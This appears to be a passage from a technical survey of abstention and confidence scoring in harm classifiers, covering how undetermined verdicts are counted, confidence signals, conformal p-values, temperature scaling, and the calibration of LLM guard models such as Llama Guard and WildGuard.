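Many evaluations have only a list of verdicts, some of them "undetermined", and no confidence scores to sort by. The evaluator has to decide how to count the undetermined verdicts. For example, suppose two classifiers, A and B, are tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless posts.

| Classifier and posts | Flagged | Cleared | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 70 | 4 | 26 |
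| A, harmless | 2 | 74 | 24 |
| B, harmful | 88 | 10 | 2 |
| B, harmless | 6 | 92 | 2 |

A is right 144 times, wrong 6 times and undetermined 50 times. B is right 180 times, wrong 16 times and undetermined 4 times.

| Treatment of undetermined verdicts | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| Counted as errors | 72.0% | 90.0% |
| Given half credit | 84.5% | 91.0% |
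| Reported as their own rate | 96.0% right, 25% undetermined | 91.8% right, 2% undetermined |

A scores higher than B if undetermined verdicts are left out, but lower if they count as errors. Leaving them out would keep rewarding A for abstaining more often. If they count as errors, a guess can never score worse than an abstention, so a developer who tunes a classifier for the score will end up with one that always guesses.

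With partial credit, the ranking depends on the amount. A scores higher than B once an undetermined verdict earns more than about 0.78 of the credit for a correct one. If an error has a penalty of 1, a credit of 0.78 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.22 for each abstention, which is the penalty for review in Chow's rule. Half credit assumes that a review is half as bad as an error, so it is not neutral. The choice belongs to the operator, who knows how burdensome a review is.

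In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a scoring scheme of this kind for language models that answer questions. A model earns 1 point for a right answer or for declining a question that has no proper answer. It loses 2 points for declining an answerable question. The penalty for a wrong answer is set separately for each question, and other language models estimated these penalties by comparing the consequences of mistakes. Half of the 15,000 questions call for a refusal.

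GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, against 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Sol declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, against 92% for Gemini, and Gemini had the higher overall score, 0.82 to 0.73. The penalties also favor answering, because declining an answerable question improves a model's score only if the penalty for answering it wrongly is greater than 2.

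Choi's malware experiments show how much the counting rule can affect published results. Choi counted both "unknown" labels and failed outputs as wrong when computing accuracy. On the files for which both of the study's methods returned a usable output, Qwen3.5-397B, asked directly for a label, was right 99.7% of the time and GLM-5.2 96.8%. When failed outputs were included, the figures were 96.2% and 95.8%, reducing Qwen's lead from 2.9 percentage points to 0.4.

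False-alarm rates depend just as much on the scoring rule. Choi also ran a simple rule-based detector on 300 harmless Linux programs. It labelled 49 benign, raised an alert on 40 and left the other 211 unknown. Its false-alarm rate was 13% with the unknowns counted, or 45% without them.

Reporting undetermined verdicts as their own rate lets readers decide how heavily to penalize them, though it doesn't establish which classifier is best. The rate is most useful when reported separately for harmful and harmless cases. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana et al., 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and recorded the classes of the rejected cases. It found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the user's objectives.

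### Test sets where half the cases are harmful

Hu balanced harmful and harmless items so that a model could not score well by flagging everything. This balance helps in comparing the two kinds of error, but it makes many other figures misleading for real traffic.

Suppose classifiers A and B screen 10,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful, and behave on each class as they did in the balanced test. A flags 70 of the 100 harmful posts and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 26% of its flags are correct, down from 97% in the balanced test. Its selective risk still improves, from 4.0% to 2.7%, because most posts are now harmless and A handles harmless posts better.

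The set of undecided posts changes most. In the test, A left 50 posts undecided, and 26 of them were harmful. It now leaves 2,402 undecided, and the number of harmful ones is still 26. Reviewers therefore find harm in about one undecided post in 92, rather than about one in two.

The ranking of classifiers by accuracy can also change when harmful content is rare. On Hu's balanced items, Gemma-2-9B was right 83% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 68%. Gemma raised false alarms on 27% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while OLMo raised false alarms on 10% and missed 54%. If 1% of content were harmful, those rates would give Gemma an accuracy of 73% and OLMo 90%, and a program that flags nothing would reach 99%. Pugnana and Ruggieri note that the error rate can mislead for selective classifiers when one class is much larger than the other.

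Hu recommends choosing the model with the lowest expected loss, calculated from both error rates, the share of content that is harmful, and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. By that formula, OLMo is the best of the six open general-purpose models when at most 5% of content is harmful and both errors are equally bad. When 1% of content is harmful, OLMo's published error rates keep it the best of the six until a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which has an even lower expected loss over that whole range.

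Reweighting corrects the proportions of the two classes but not the kinds of cases in them. One of Hu's seven sources consists partly of harmless prompts that its creators wrote to provoke false alarms, so ordinary traffic may be easier to classify. Other test sets are too easy. In Choi's collection, a classifier given only the type of processor each program was built for reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 87% on Windows files and 84% on Linux files.

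Test sets also tend to leave out the cases that abstention is meant for. One of Hu's sources has human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5, and Hu dropped every item rated 3. The main malware collection that Herzog and colleagues used leaves out apps that exactly one antivirus engine flagged. Removing such cases makes the labels cleaner, but a classifier's coverage will probably be higher on the remaining cases than in use.

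### The error of the whole system

A classifier that abstains on all 100 harmful posts in a set of 10,000 and clears the other 9,900 would have 99% coverage and zero selective risk. This would be an excellent system if people reviewed the 100 posts, but it would block none of them if undecided posts went online automatically.

The less extreme case of A and B shows the same dependence. The table uses the 10,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful, and the earlier illustrative penalties of 100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a review. Fallible reviewers again miss 20% of harmful posts and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones.

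| What happens to undetermined posts | A: misses | A: false alarms | A: total cost | B: misses | B: false alarms | B: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review | 4 | 198 | 7,184 | 10 | 594 | 7,340 |
| Fallible review | 9 | 317 | 8,892 | 10 | 604 | 7,479 |
| All cleared | 30 | 198 | 4,980 | 12 | 594 | 7,140 |
| All blocked | 4 | 2,574 | 26,140 | 10 | 792 | 8,920 |

A has the lower total cost if the reviewers are perfect, and B does if they make mistakes. This difference can't be seen from A's selective risk, which is the same in all four rows. Blocking all undecided posts is far worse for A, because 2,376 of its undecided posts are harmless. The cheapest option in the table is to use A and clear every post it leaves undecided. Only 1.1% of those posts are harmful, which is below the 2% at which even a perfect review starts to be worth its cost. This would save money but let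 through 30 harmful posts, compared with 9 under fallible review.

Some studies don't do this calculation. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) counts deferred images, which radiologists review separately, as neither diagnosed nor correct. This keeps the radiologists' work from inflating the classifier's score, but it doesn't show how many patients would end up with a wrong diagnosis.

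Measuring the error of a whole moderation system requires checking a random sample of all posts after the final decision, including those that no person has seen. If 1% of posts are harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten harmful posts, too few to distinguish a system that misses 10% of them from one that misses 30%. Sampling more heavily among posts with higher harm scores, then weighting the results back to the real proportions, gives a better estimate for the same work. The sample must still include some posts that the classifier confidently cleared, or the estimate will leave out its confident misses.

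## Signals that show which cases are doubtful

The confidence score used with an abstention threshold can come from the classifier's own output, from running a language model several times, or from comparing a case with the training data, and each source misses different errors.

### Class probability and margin

A neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The highest of these probabilities is the most common confidence signal and requires no extra computation. It is low for ambiguous cases, where the two leading classes have similar logits, but it can be high for a novel file if one logit is much higher than the rest.

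The margin is the difference between the two highest logits. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) proposed margin-based scores because softmax probabilities are sensitive to the overall scale of the logits. The choice of signal can matter a lot when there are many classes. Heng and Soh's *Know When to Abstain* (2025) compared signals for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on a test with 1,000 kinds of object. The AURC, an average error rate, was 9.1% with the highest probability and 4.8% with the margin.

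In a safety classifier with two classes, the margin adds little to the highest probability because both signals put cases in the same order. If the margin is $m$, the highest probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which rises whenever $m$ rises. The only exception is above a margin of about 17, where 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1 and only the margin still distinguishes cases.

### Signals from language models

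A guard model usually writes its verdict as a word, and the probability it gave that word can serve as its confidence. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60, "safe" has 0.20, and other tokens share the rest. Ignoring the other tokens gives 0.60/0.80, or 75%, for "unsafe". This signal requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It can also be misleading when a model writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the model writes it, so the word gets a probability near 1 even if a second run would have reached the opposite answer. Rabanser and Papernot add that small changes to the examples in a prompt can have effects large enough to hide the differences a researcher wants to measure.

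Stated confidence avoids the problem of access, because the operator can ask the model for a number. But the model generates that number as it does any other text, and the ratings are often coarse. Suppose a model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and gives 10% of its verdicts a 10 and 60% a 9. The operator can then choose a coverage of 10% or 70%, but nothing in between without breaking ties at random.

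Another signal is agreement between repeated answers. For free text, researchers often use semantic entropy, which groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes $-\sum q_i \ln q_i$ from each group's share $q_i$. Ten identical answers give 0, and a split of seven to three gives 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, entropy and the size of the majority rank cases in the same order of doubt.

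Running a guard model repeatedly on the same input adds little when it answers with a single word, because the votes only estimate the token probability, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points for ten runs. Repetition is more useful when the model reasons before answering, since its reasoning may differ between runs, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave factual questions to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and withheld the answers with the lowest confidence. The choice of signal made a large difference to how many of the withheld answers were wrong. The share was 59% when they measured confidence by the answer's average token probability and 85% when they used semantic entropy.

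They also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. A probe needs labelled answers for training, but it adds very little work per question, whereas semantic entropy requires several runs of the model. These results concern trivia, not harmful content. *Safety-Flag* and *CorrectGuard* examine whether a guard model's confidence reveals its mistakes. An operator can also combine signals, as *LLM Performance Predictors* does for content moderation.

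### Distance from the training data

A network's inner layers represent each case as a list of numbers, called features, so one can measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far it is from the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary together. A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to, say, the 25th closest training case. Both can miss ambiguity, because a borderline post may lie in the middle of the training data, among both harmful and harmless posts.

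Distance alone was a poor general guide to errors in Heng and Soh's tests. For a model that classified Amazon reviews, the AURC (lower is better) was 12.2% with the highest class probability, 19.4% with nearest neighbours and 20.6% with the Mahalanobis distance. Distance still did worse even when the test included reviews unlike the training set, where the figures were 13.9%, 21.3% and 22.2%.

### Conformal p-values

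A distance of 8 is hard to interpret by itself. A conformal p-value puts it on a known scale by comparing it with the distances of cases in a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training.

Suppose nine harmless calibration files lie at distances 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9 from the harmless training files. Nine harmful calibration files lie at distances 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 14 from the harmful training files. To test whether a new file could be harmless, measure its distance from the harmless training files and count the harmless calibration files that are at least as far away. Add one for the new file itself, then divide by ten, the number of files in the comparison:

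$$p = \frac{\text{calibration files at least as far away} + 1}{\text{calibration files} + 1}.$$

We then do the same for "harmful". A low p-value means the file would be unusual for that class, and here we rule out any label with a p-value of 0.10 or less.

| New file | Distance from harmless | p-value, harmless | Distance from harmful | p-value, harmful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.7 | 15 | 0.1 | Harmless |
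| B | 6 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.5 | Abstain: both labels fit |
| C | 20 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.1 | Abstain: neither label fits |

The two p-values show that the classifier should abstain on file B because it is ambiguous and on file C because it is novel. A single class probability can't distinguish between these reasons.

The method guarantees that a harmless file has at most a 10% chance of losing the "harmless" label, and likewise for harmful files. If a new harmless file comes from the same source as the nine harmless calibration files, each of the ten is equally likely to be the farthest away. The new file gets a p-value of 0.1 only if it is the farthest, which happens at most one time in ten. The same reasoning works for any cutoff and any measure of distance, though a bad measure will leave both labels on most files. With n calibration files in a class, the cutoff can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a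 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration files in each class.

Even with this 10% limit on errors, far fewer than 90% of the detector's "harmful" verdicts may be correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are harmful, and 10% of the 9,900 harmless ones lose the "harmless" label but keep the "harmful" one. The detector then raises 990 false alarms, so even if it also flags all 100 harmful files, only about 9% of its flags are correct. The 10% limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate with an unlucky set of nine files can exceed it.

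The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases, because a new file is then no longer equally likely to have any rank among them. If a new compiler moved all harmless software 5 units farther from the training files, files like the nine in the calibration set would lie at distances from 7 to 14, and five of the nine would lose the "harmless" label.

Deliberate change is worse. If malware authors imitate harmless programs until their files have the same distances as file A, every one of those files gets a confident "harmless" verdict, and nothing in the p-values shows that the guarantee has failed. (Transcend and Transcendent, two systems for detecting when malware detectors have become outdated, build on conformal p-values.)

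### Better calibration without better ranking

Chow's rule compares probabilities with fixed limits, so the probabilities need to be calibrated. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate them, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$. An operator uses labelled data to choose $T$ so that the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. For an overconfident network, $T$ is greater than 1.

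With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the error ranking. The proof takes two lines:

1. After scaling, a case with margin $m$ has confidence $s_T(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, which increases with $m$ for every $T > 0$.
2. So $s_T(m_A) > s_T(m_B)$ exactly when $m_A > m_B$, whatever the value of $T$, and at any given coverage the classifier accepts the same cases and makes the same errors.

For example, margins of 4 and 2 give confidences of 98% and 88%. With $T = 2$ these become 88% and 73%, but the first case still has the higher confidence.

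With three or more classes, changing the temperature $T$ can change how cases rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot compare a case with logits −2, −3 and −3 to one with logits 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has higher confidence at $T = 1$ (57.6% versus 51.2%), but the second has higher confidence at $T = 3$ (42.8% versus 41.1%). They argue that such swaps are rare and can improve selection only slightly.

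The proof also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If misses are worse than false alarms, temperature scaling can change which case should be reviewed first. The two earlier posts had a 0.08 and a 0.40 probability of harm. With a loss of 100 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, the first went to review because its best verdict had the higher expected loss. If the classifier turns out to be underconfident and the right temperature is 0.5, the probabilities become 0.0075 and 0.31. The expected losses of the best verdicts are then 0.75 and 6.9, so the second post should go to review instead.

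Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, found that temperature scaling does little to improve error ranking. The main test used a small image network with 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008, which is nearly perfect. This error is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, computed over groups of cases with similar confidence. But the E-AURC, which measures how far the ranking falls short of the best possible one, barely changed, from 0.086 to 0.085. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the E-AURC to 0.065, because the networks disagree more on some cases than on others, which gives the ranking new information.

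Some other calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for instance, gives all cases in a range of scores the same confidence. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for abstention because it makes the choice of which cases in a range to abstain on random.

### The gap between real and ideal selection

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy, $a$, but accepts all its right verdicts before any wrong one. At coverage $c$, the ideal classifier's accuracy on accepted cases is 1 if $c \le a$ and $a/c$ otherwise. The gap is the difference between this and the real classifier's accuracy at the same coverage. For example, if a moderator is right on 90% of all posts, an ideal ordering would make no errors at 80% coverage. If the moderator is actually right on 96% of the posts it accepts at that coverage, the gap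 is four percentage points. The average gap over all coverage levels is the E-AURC.

They bound the measured gap by a sum of five terms, one for each of the causes listed earlier:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

| Term | Source of the shortfall | What can reduce it |
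|---|---|---|
| Bayes | The input does not settle the label | Repeated labelling, if the noise is in the labels |
| Approximation | The model is too weak for the task | A larger or better-trained model |
| Ranking | The confidence score accepts the wrong cases | Ensembles, or a score that uses the model's features |
| Statistical | The test sample is small | More labelled cases |
| Miscellaneous | Training was imperfect, or the data changed | Better training, adaptation to the new data |

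The terms work better as a list of causes than as a sum, because the inequality can fail as stated. Suppose every post has a 30% chance of being harmful and the classifier labels them all harmful, so it is right 30% of the time. At 30% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 30%, a gap of 70 points. Under the definitions, Bayes noise accounts for only 30 of those points, and approximation and ranking account for none, even with unlimited data.

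Knowing the cause of the gap still matters, because a better confidence score can reduce only some of its terms. For the fully encrypted programs, almost the whole gap is Bayes noise, so no rescoring of the same features would help.

A test on language models shows how much this noise can matter. The researchers had two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 answer the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and used the probability of the first answer token as confidence. The E-AURC was 0.107 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the one with 12 billion. The smaller model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Some of that difference arises because the E-AURC depends on the error rate. But a random ordering has an expected E-AURC of at most 0.37, so on the noisiest questions the token probability closed at most about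 14% of the gap between a random ordering and a perfect one.

Rabanser and Papernot also check whether the ranking can be improved by training a second, small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence score omits useful information. In their image experiments, the second network was almost no better than the confidence score on a problem with ten classes, but a good deal better on harder ones with 100 and 196 classes. Temperature scaling did not remove that advantage, but an ensemble mostly did.

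### Likelihood-ratio selection

Distance from the training data says whether a case is unusual, when the useful question is whether the classifier tends to be wrong on cases like it. Heng and Soh therefore compare a new case with two groups of training cases, those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. In theory, the best score is the likelihood ratio

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

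where $p_c(x)$ is the density of correctly classified cases around $x$ and $p_w(x)$ is the density of misclassified ones. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other rule that withholds the same share of right verdicts lets fewer wrong ones through. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio also puts cases in order of their probability of being classified correctly.

The true densities are unknown, so the method estimates them from distances. One version divides the distance to nearby misclassified cases by the distance to nearby correct ones, takes the logarithm, and averages over several neighbours. A post at distance 2 from the correct cases and 6 from the misclassified ones scores $\ln 3$, or 1.1. A post far from both, at distances 50 and 55, scores only 0.1, so a low score can also indicate a novel post. Another version uses Mahalanobis distances. Heng and Soh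 got their best results by adding either score to the margin or the highest probability.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and on three altered versions of it: newly gathered photographs, sketches and digitally corrupted pictures. The image models, CLIP and EVA, chose among 1,000 classes. The altered test sets also included the original photographs, just as a real stream of data would include familiar cases. The table gives the average AURC over the four image collections and the AURC on the changed Amazon reviews.

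| Model and data | Highest probability | Margin | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 11.5% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| EVA, images | 5.4% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 13.9% | 14.1% | 13.6% |

On images, about four fifths of the improvement over the highest probability came from the margin alone. A two-class classifier can't get that part, because its margin and highest probability rank cases in the same order. The likelihood ratio gave a further reduction of 13% for CLIP and 6% for EVA. On reviews, the whole improvement was 2%. Reviews are closer than photographs to the posts and prompts that a safety classifier reads, so the 2% figure is probably the better guide.

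The method needs little labelled data. On the original ImageNet, the AURC for CLIP was 4.0% with all the labelled pictures and 4.6% with 1% of them, compared with 4.8% for the margin alone. But the training data must include cases that the classifier gets wrong, and a malware detector that fits its training data almost perfectly gets few of them wrong. Its errors on a new malware family may also look nothing like its old errors.

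### Training a model to abstain

All these methods add a selector to an already trained model. Abstention can also be part of the training. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained a network, described in *SelectiveNet*, to classify and select at the same time, so that it could concentrate on the cases it would accept. They reported a consistently better trade-off between risk and coverage than earlier methods on several datasets.

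Joint training also changes the predictor, so this result doesn't show that the network had learned to select better. Researchers later kept networks trained this way but replaced their built-in selectors with a threshold on the ordinary class scores. Selective risk fell further at every coverage level and on every dataset they tried. The joint training had produced better predictions, but the learned selector was worse than the simple threshold.

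Zhang and colleagues found much the same in language models. They studied TruthRL, a training method that gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. To separate its effects, they broke the selective risk at coverage $c$ into parts:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

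Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and must withhold 300 answers. If 240 of the withheld answers are wrong, 160 errors remain among the other 700, a selective risk of 22.9%. If training also corrects a net 50 answers, 110 errors remain and the risk falls to 15.7%, although the model is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

The comparison covered three models and three sets of factual questions. A semantic-entropy threshold on the original model had an average $G_{\text{dis}}$ of 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL did better on $G_{\text{ans}}$, averaging 5.1 percentage points. A threshold has a $G_{\text{ans}}$ of zero because it doesn't change the answers themselves.

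Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only to answer correctly, and set a threshold on a probe's confidence afterwards. At equal coverage, this method had a lower selective risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk averaged 1.5 points lower across all 27. The advantage came from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower. R-Tuning, an older method that trains models on examples of saying "I don't know", did worse than a threshold on the untrained model's semantic entropy, with an average risk of 29.0% against 23.6%.

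A threshold is also easier to adjust than an abstention reward. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, its coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings, and a lower reward did not always make the model answer more. If the review queue fills up, a moderation team can change coverage in a minute by moving the threshold.

The threshold needs checking after any further training. Training for accuracy made the models' own confidence signals less reliable in some cases, particularly for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe remained more reliable because the researchers refitted it to each trained model.

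## LLM guard models: whether confidence reveals their mistakes

A guard model usually writes its verdict as one word, and the relative probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" give both its estimate of the probability of harm and its confidence. If the logit for "unsafe" is 0.2 higher than the logit for "safe", the confidence is 55%, and if it is 5 higher, the confidence is 99.3%. The guard writes the same word in both cases, so software that reads only the word can't send the first prompt to a reviewer and block the second. Operators who run an open guard themselves can keep the probability without extra computation. Commercial guards often return only the decision, as *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) points out.

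### Calibration of guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) computed this probability for nine open guards on 12 benchmarks. The calibration errors were large. On prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average error, 14.4 percentage points, and the first version of Meta's Llama Guard averaged 28.5. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

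Operators most need fine-grained confidence scores in that range. In the earlier cost example, a classifier should clear a case only if the probability of harm is below 0.02, so a guard has to distinguish "safe" at 99% confidence from "safe" at 97%.

Some of Liu and colleagues' figures indicate underconfidence, although they describe the guards as overconfident. On 239 HarmBench prompts, all of them harmful, Llama Guard 2 missed 11.3% and had a calibration error of 30.3 percentage points. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 11.3 points of that error, the share of verdicts that were wrong. At least 19 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. An operator who reviewed this guard's low-confidence verdicts would spend time on harmful prompts it had already caught.

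When a guard judges an answer, its confidence can also depend on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge an answer consisting of a single space, it gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer guards by pairing each of 250 harmless answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of answers flagged by 13 percentage points for Llama Guard 4 and by 42 for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers, were almost unaffected.

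Recalibration helped more when it used examples from the collection being tested. Liu and colleagues first fitted a temperature on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and contrasting harmful ones. This lowered Llama Guard's average calibration error on answers from 22.7 to 19.4 points, but it lowered Llama Guard 3's error on prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix, only from 20.5 to 20.4. Fitting the temperature on 100 WildGuardMix examples instead lowered that error to 16.4.

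The study also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. This method divides the probability the guard gives each label by the probability it gives that label for a blank prompt. It lowered the average calibration error on prompts for five of six guards, but it can change verdicts as well as confidence. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction it flags every prompt whose original probability of harm was above 0.5%. Its calibration error fell from 4.4 to 0.2 points on a benchmark containing only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where 69% of the prompts are harmless.

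Newer guards are not reliably better calibrated. Lek and colleagues measured average calibration errors of 9.5 points for Llama Guard 3, 12.7 for Llama Guard 4, and 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard when its middle label was counted as unsafe. Negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors most heavily, was 1.69 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. Yet Qwen3Guard was the best of all the guards at scoring harmful items above harmless ones.

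The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest calibration error, at 8.8 points. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It then calculates the probability of harm from the difference between the two results, so the score depends on words throughout the text rather than on one verdict token.

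Unfamiliar formats cause larger errors. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on the logs of AI agents and on cases to be judged under a policy supplied with the input. Every public guard tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of these formats. Guards are also poorly calibrated on unfinished answers. *ProbGuard* reports calibration errors of about 0.22 to 0.42 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.11 to 0.28 for Qwen3Guard when they saw only the first ten tokens. Ten tokens often don't show whether an answer will be harmful, but a calibrated guard would still give such cases a probability close to the share that turn out harmful.

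Training a guard on several formats can improve its calibration. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases and wrote each as a prompt, an answer, a conversation and two kinds of agent log. They trained a small guard to match its confidence on one version to the average probability it gave the correct label on the others, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. On three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats, its calibration error was on average 35 points lower than the original guard's. Its F1 score rose by 45 points, so much of the improvement in calibration probably came from being right more often.

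### Error ranking in Safety-Flag

Calibration matters for setting a threshold, but an operator who can review only a fixed number of verdicts mainly needs the classifier to be less confident in its mistakes than in its correct verdicts. Hu's *Safety-Flag* tests this for six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards. Its balanced test set has about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, including conversations, jailbreak attempts, slurs, insults without slurs, and everyday moral judgments. The general-purpose models answered (A) to flag an item or (B) not to flag it, and Hu computed their confidence from the probabilities of the two letters.

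| Model | Error, all items | Error, most confident 80% | Error, most confident 50% | AURC | Quality of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 0.048 | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0.082 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 0.096 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 0.137 | 54% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 0.246 | 29% |
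| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 0.300 | 49% |

A model with more errors has a higher AURC, so the last column rescales each model's AURC from 0% (the value expected of a random ordering) to 100% (the best possible value for the same error rate). By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B orders its verdicts moderately well, although its AURC is the worst, mainly because it flags 85% of harmless items. OLMo-2-7B has the weakest ordering.

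This is partly because OLMo's confidence is not comparable across kinds of content. Sending the least confident half of each benchmark to review, instead of the least confident half of the whole collection, lowers the average error on the rest from 24.7% to 19.3%. A moderation team with several kinds of content may therefore do better with a separate threshold for each.

All six models were overconfident. The best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. At a temperature of 9, a verdict whose logits differ by 9 has 73% confidence instead of 99.99%. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, for example from 16.9 to 3.7 points for Gemma, without changing any verdict or any error rate in the table. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, and both halves came from the same seven sources. Results from Liu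 and colleagues suggest that the improvement would be much smaller on new kinds of data.

The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was better calibrated than the token probability for every model but ranked errors less well, giving a worse AURC. Agreement among five sampled answers also gave a worse AURC than the token probability.

Even the token probability partly measures a preference for one answer letter. Hu swapped the meanings of (A) and (B) for four models on three benchmarks. In four of the 12 pairs of model and benchmark, the model's errors changed from mostly missed harmful items to mostly false alarms, or the reverse. On the moral judgments, OLMo missed 80% of harmful items and flagged 3% of harmless ones before the swap. Afterward it missed 2% and flagged 73%, so its confidence in the first test is very unlikely to have measured its uncertainty about harm.

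The dedicated guards output their usual verdict words. Hu averaged their results over six benchmarks after excluding the moral judgments, which a content guard's policy doesn't cover.

| System | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2 points | 0.069 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6 points | 0.083 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5 points | 0.094 |
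| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8 points | 0.174 |
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5 points | 0.140 |

Three of the four guards have a lower AURC than the average general model, mostly because they make fewer errors. The guards' confidence separates errors from correct answers about as well as that of most general models, roughly 40–60% of the way from random to perfect ordering. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage because their training data overlap with the benchmarks of the same names.

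ShieldGemma misses most of the harmful items in the BeaverTails benchmark because its policy covers only four types of harm, while the benchmark defines harm much more broadly. A confidence threshold can't correct this mismatch, because a guard can be rightly confident that an item doesn't break its own policy even when the item breaks the operator's.

Safety-Flag is a better guide to method than to the performance of current systems. The six general models have 7 to 32 billion parameters and came out by early 2025. All items are in English, and each requires a single decision rather than a longer exchange. The newest model Hu tried, gpt-5.4-mini, classified 85.6% of items correctly and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones, but its provider hides token probabilities, so Hu could not compute its AURC.

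### Guards that reason first

A guard that writes out its reasoning may provide no usable confidence score. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined one such guard, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. Of its verdict scores, 99.8% were at 0 or 1. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless items, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches).

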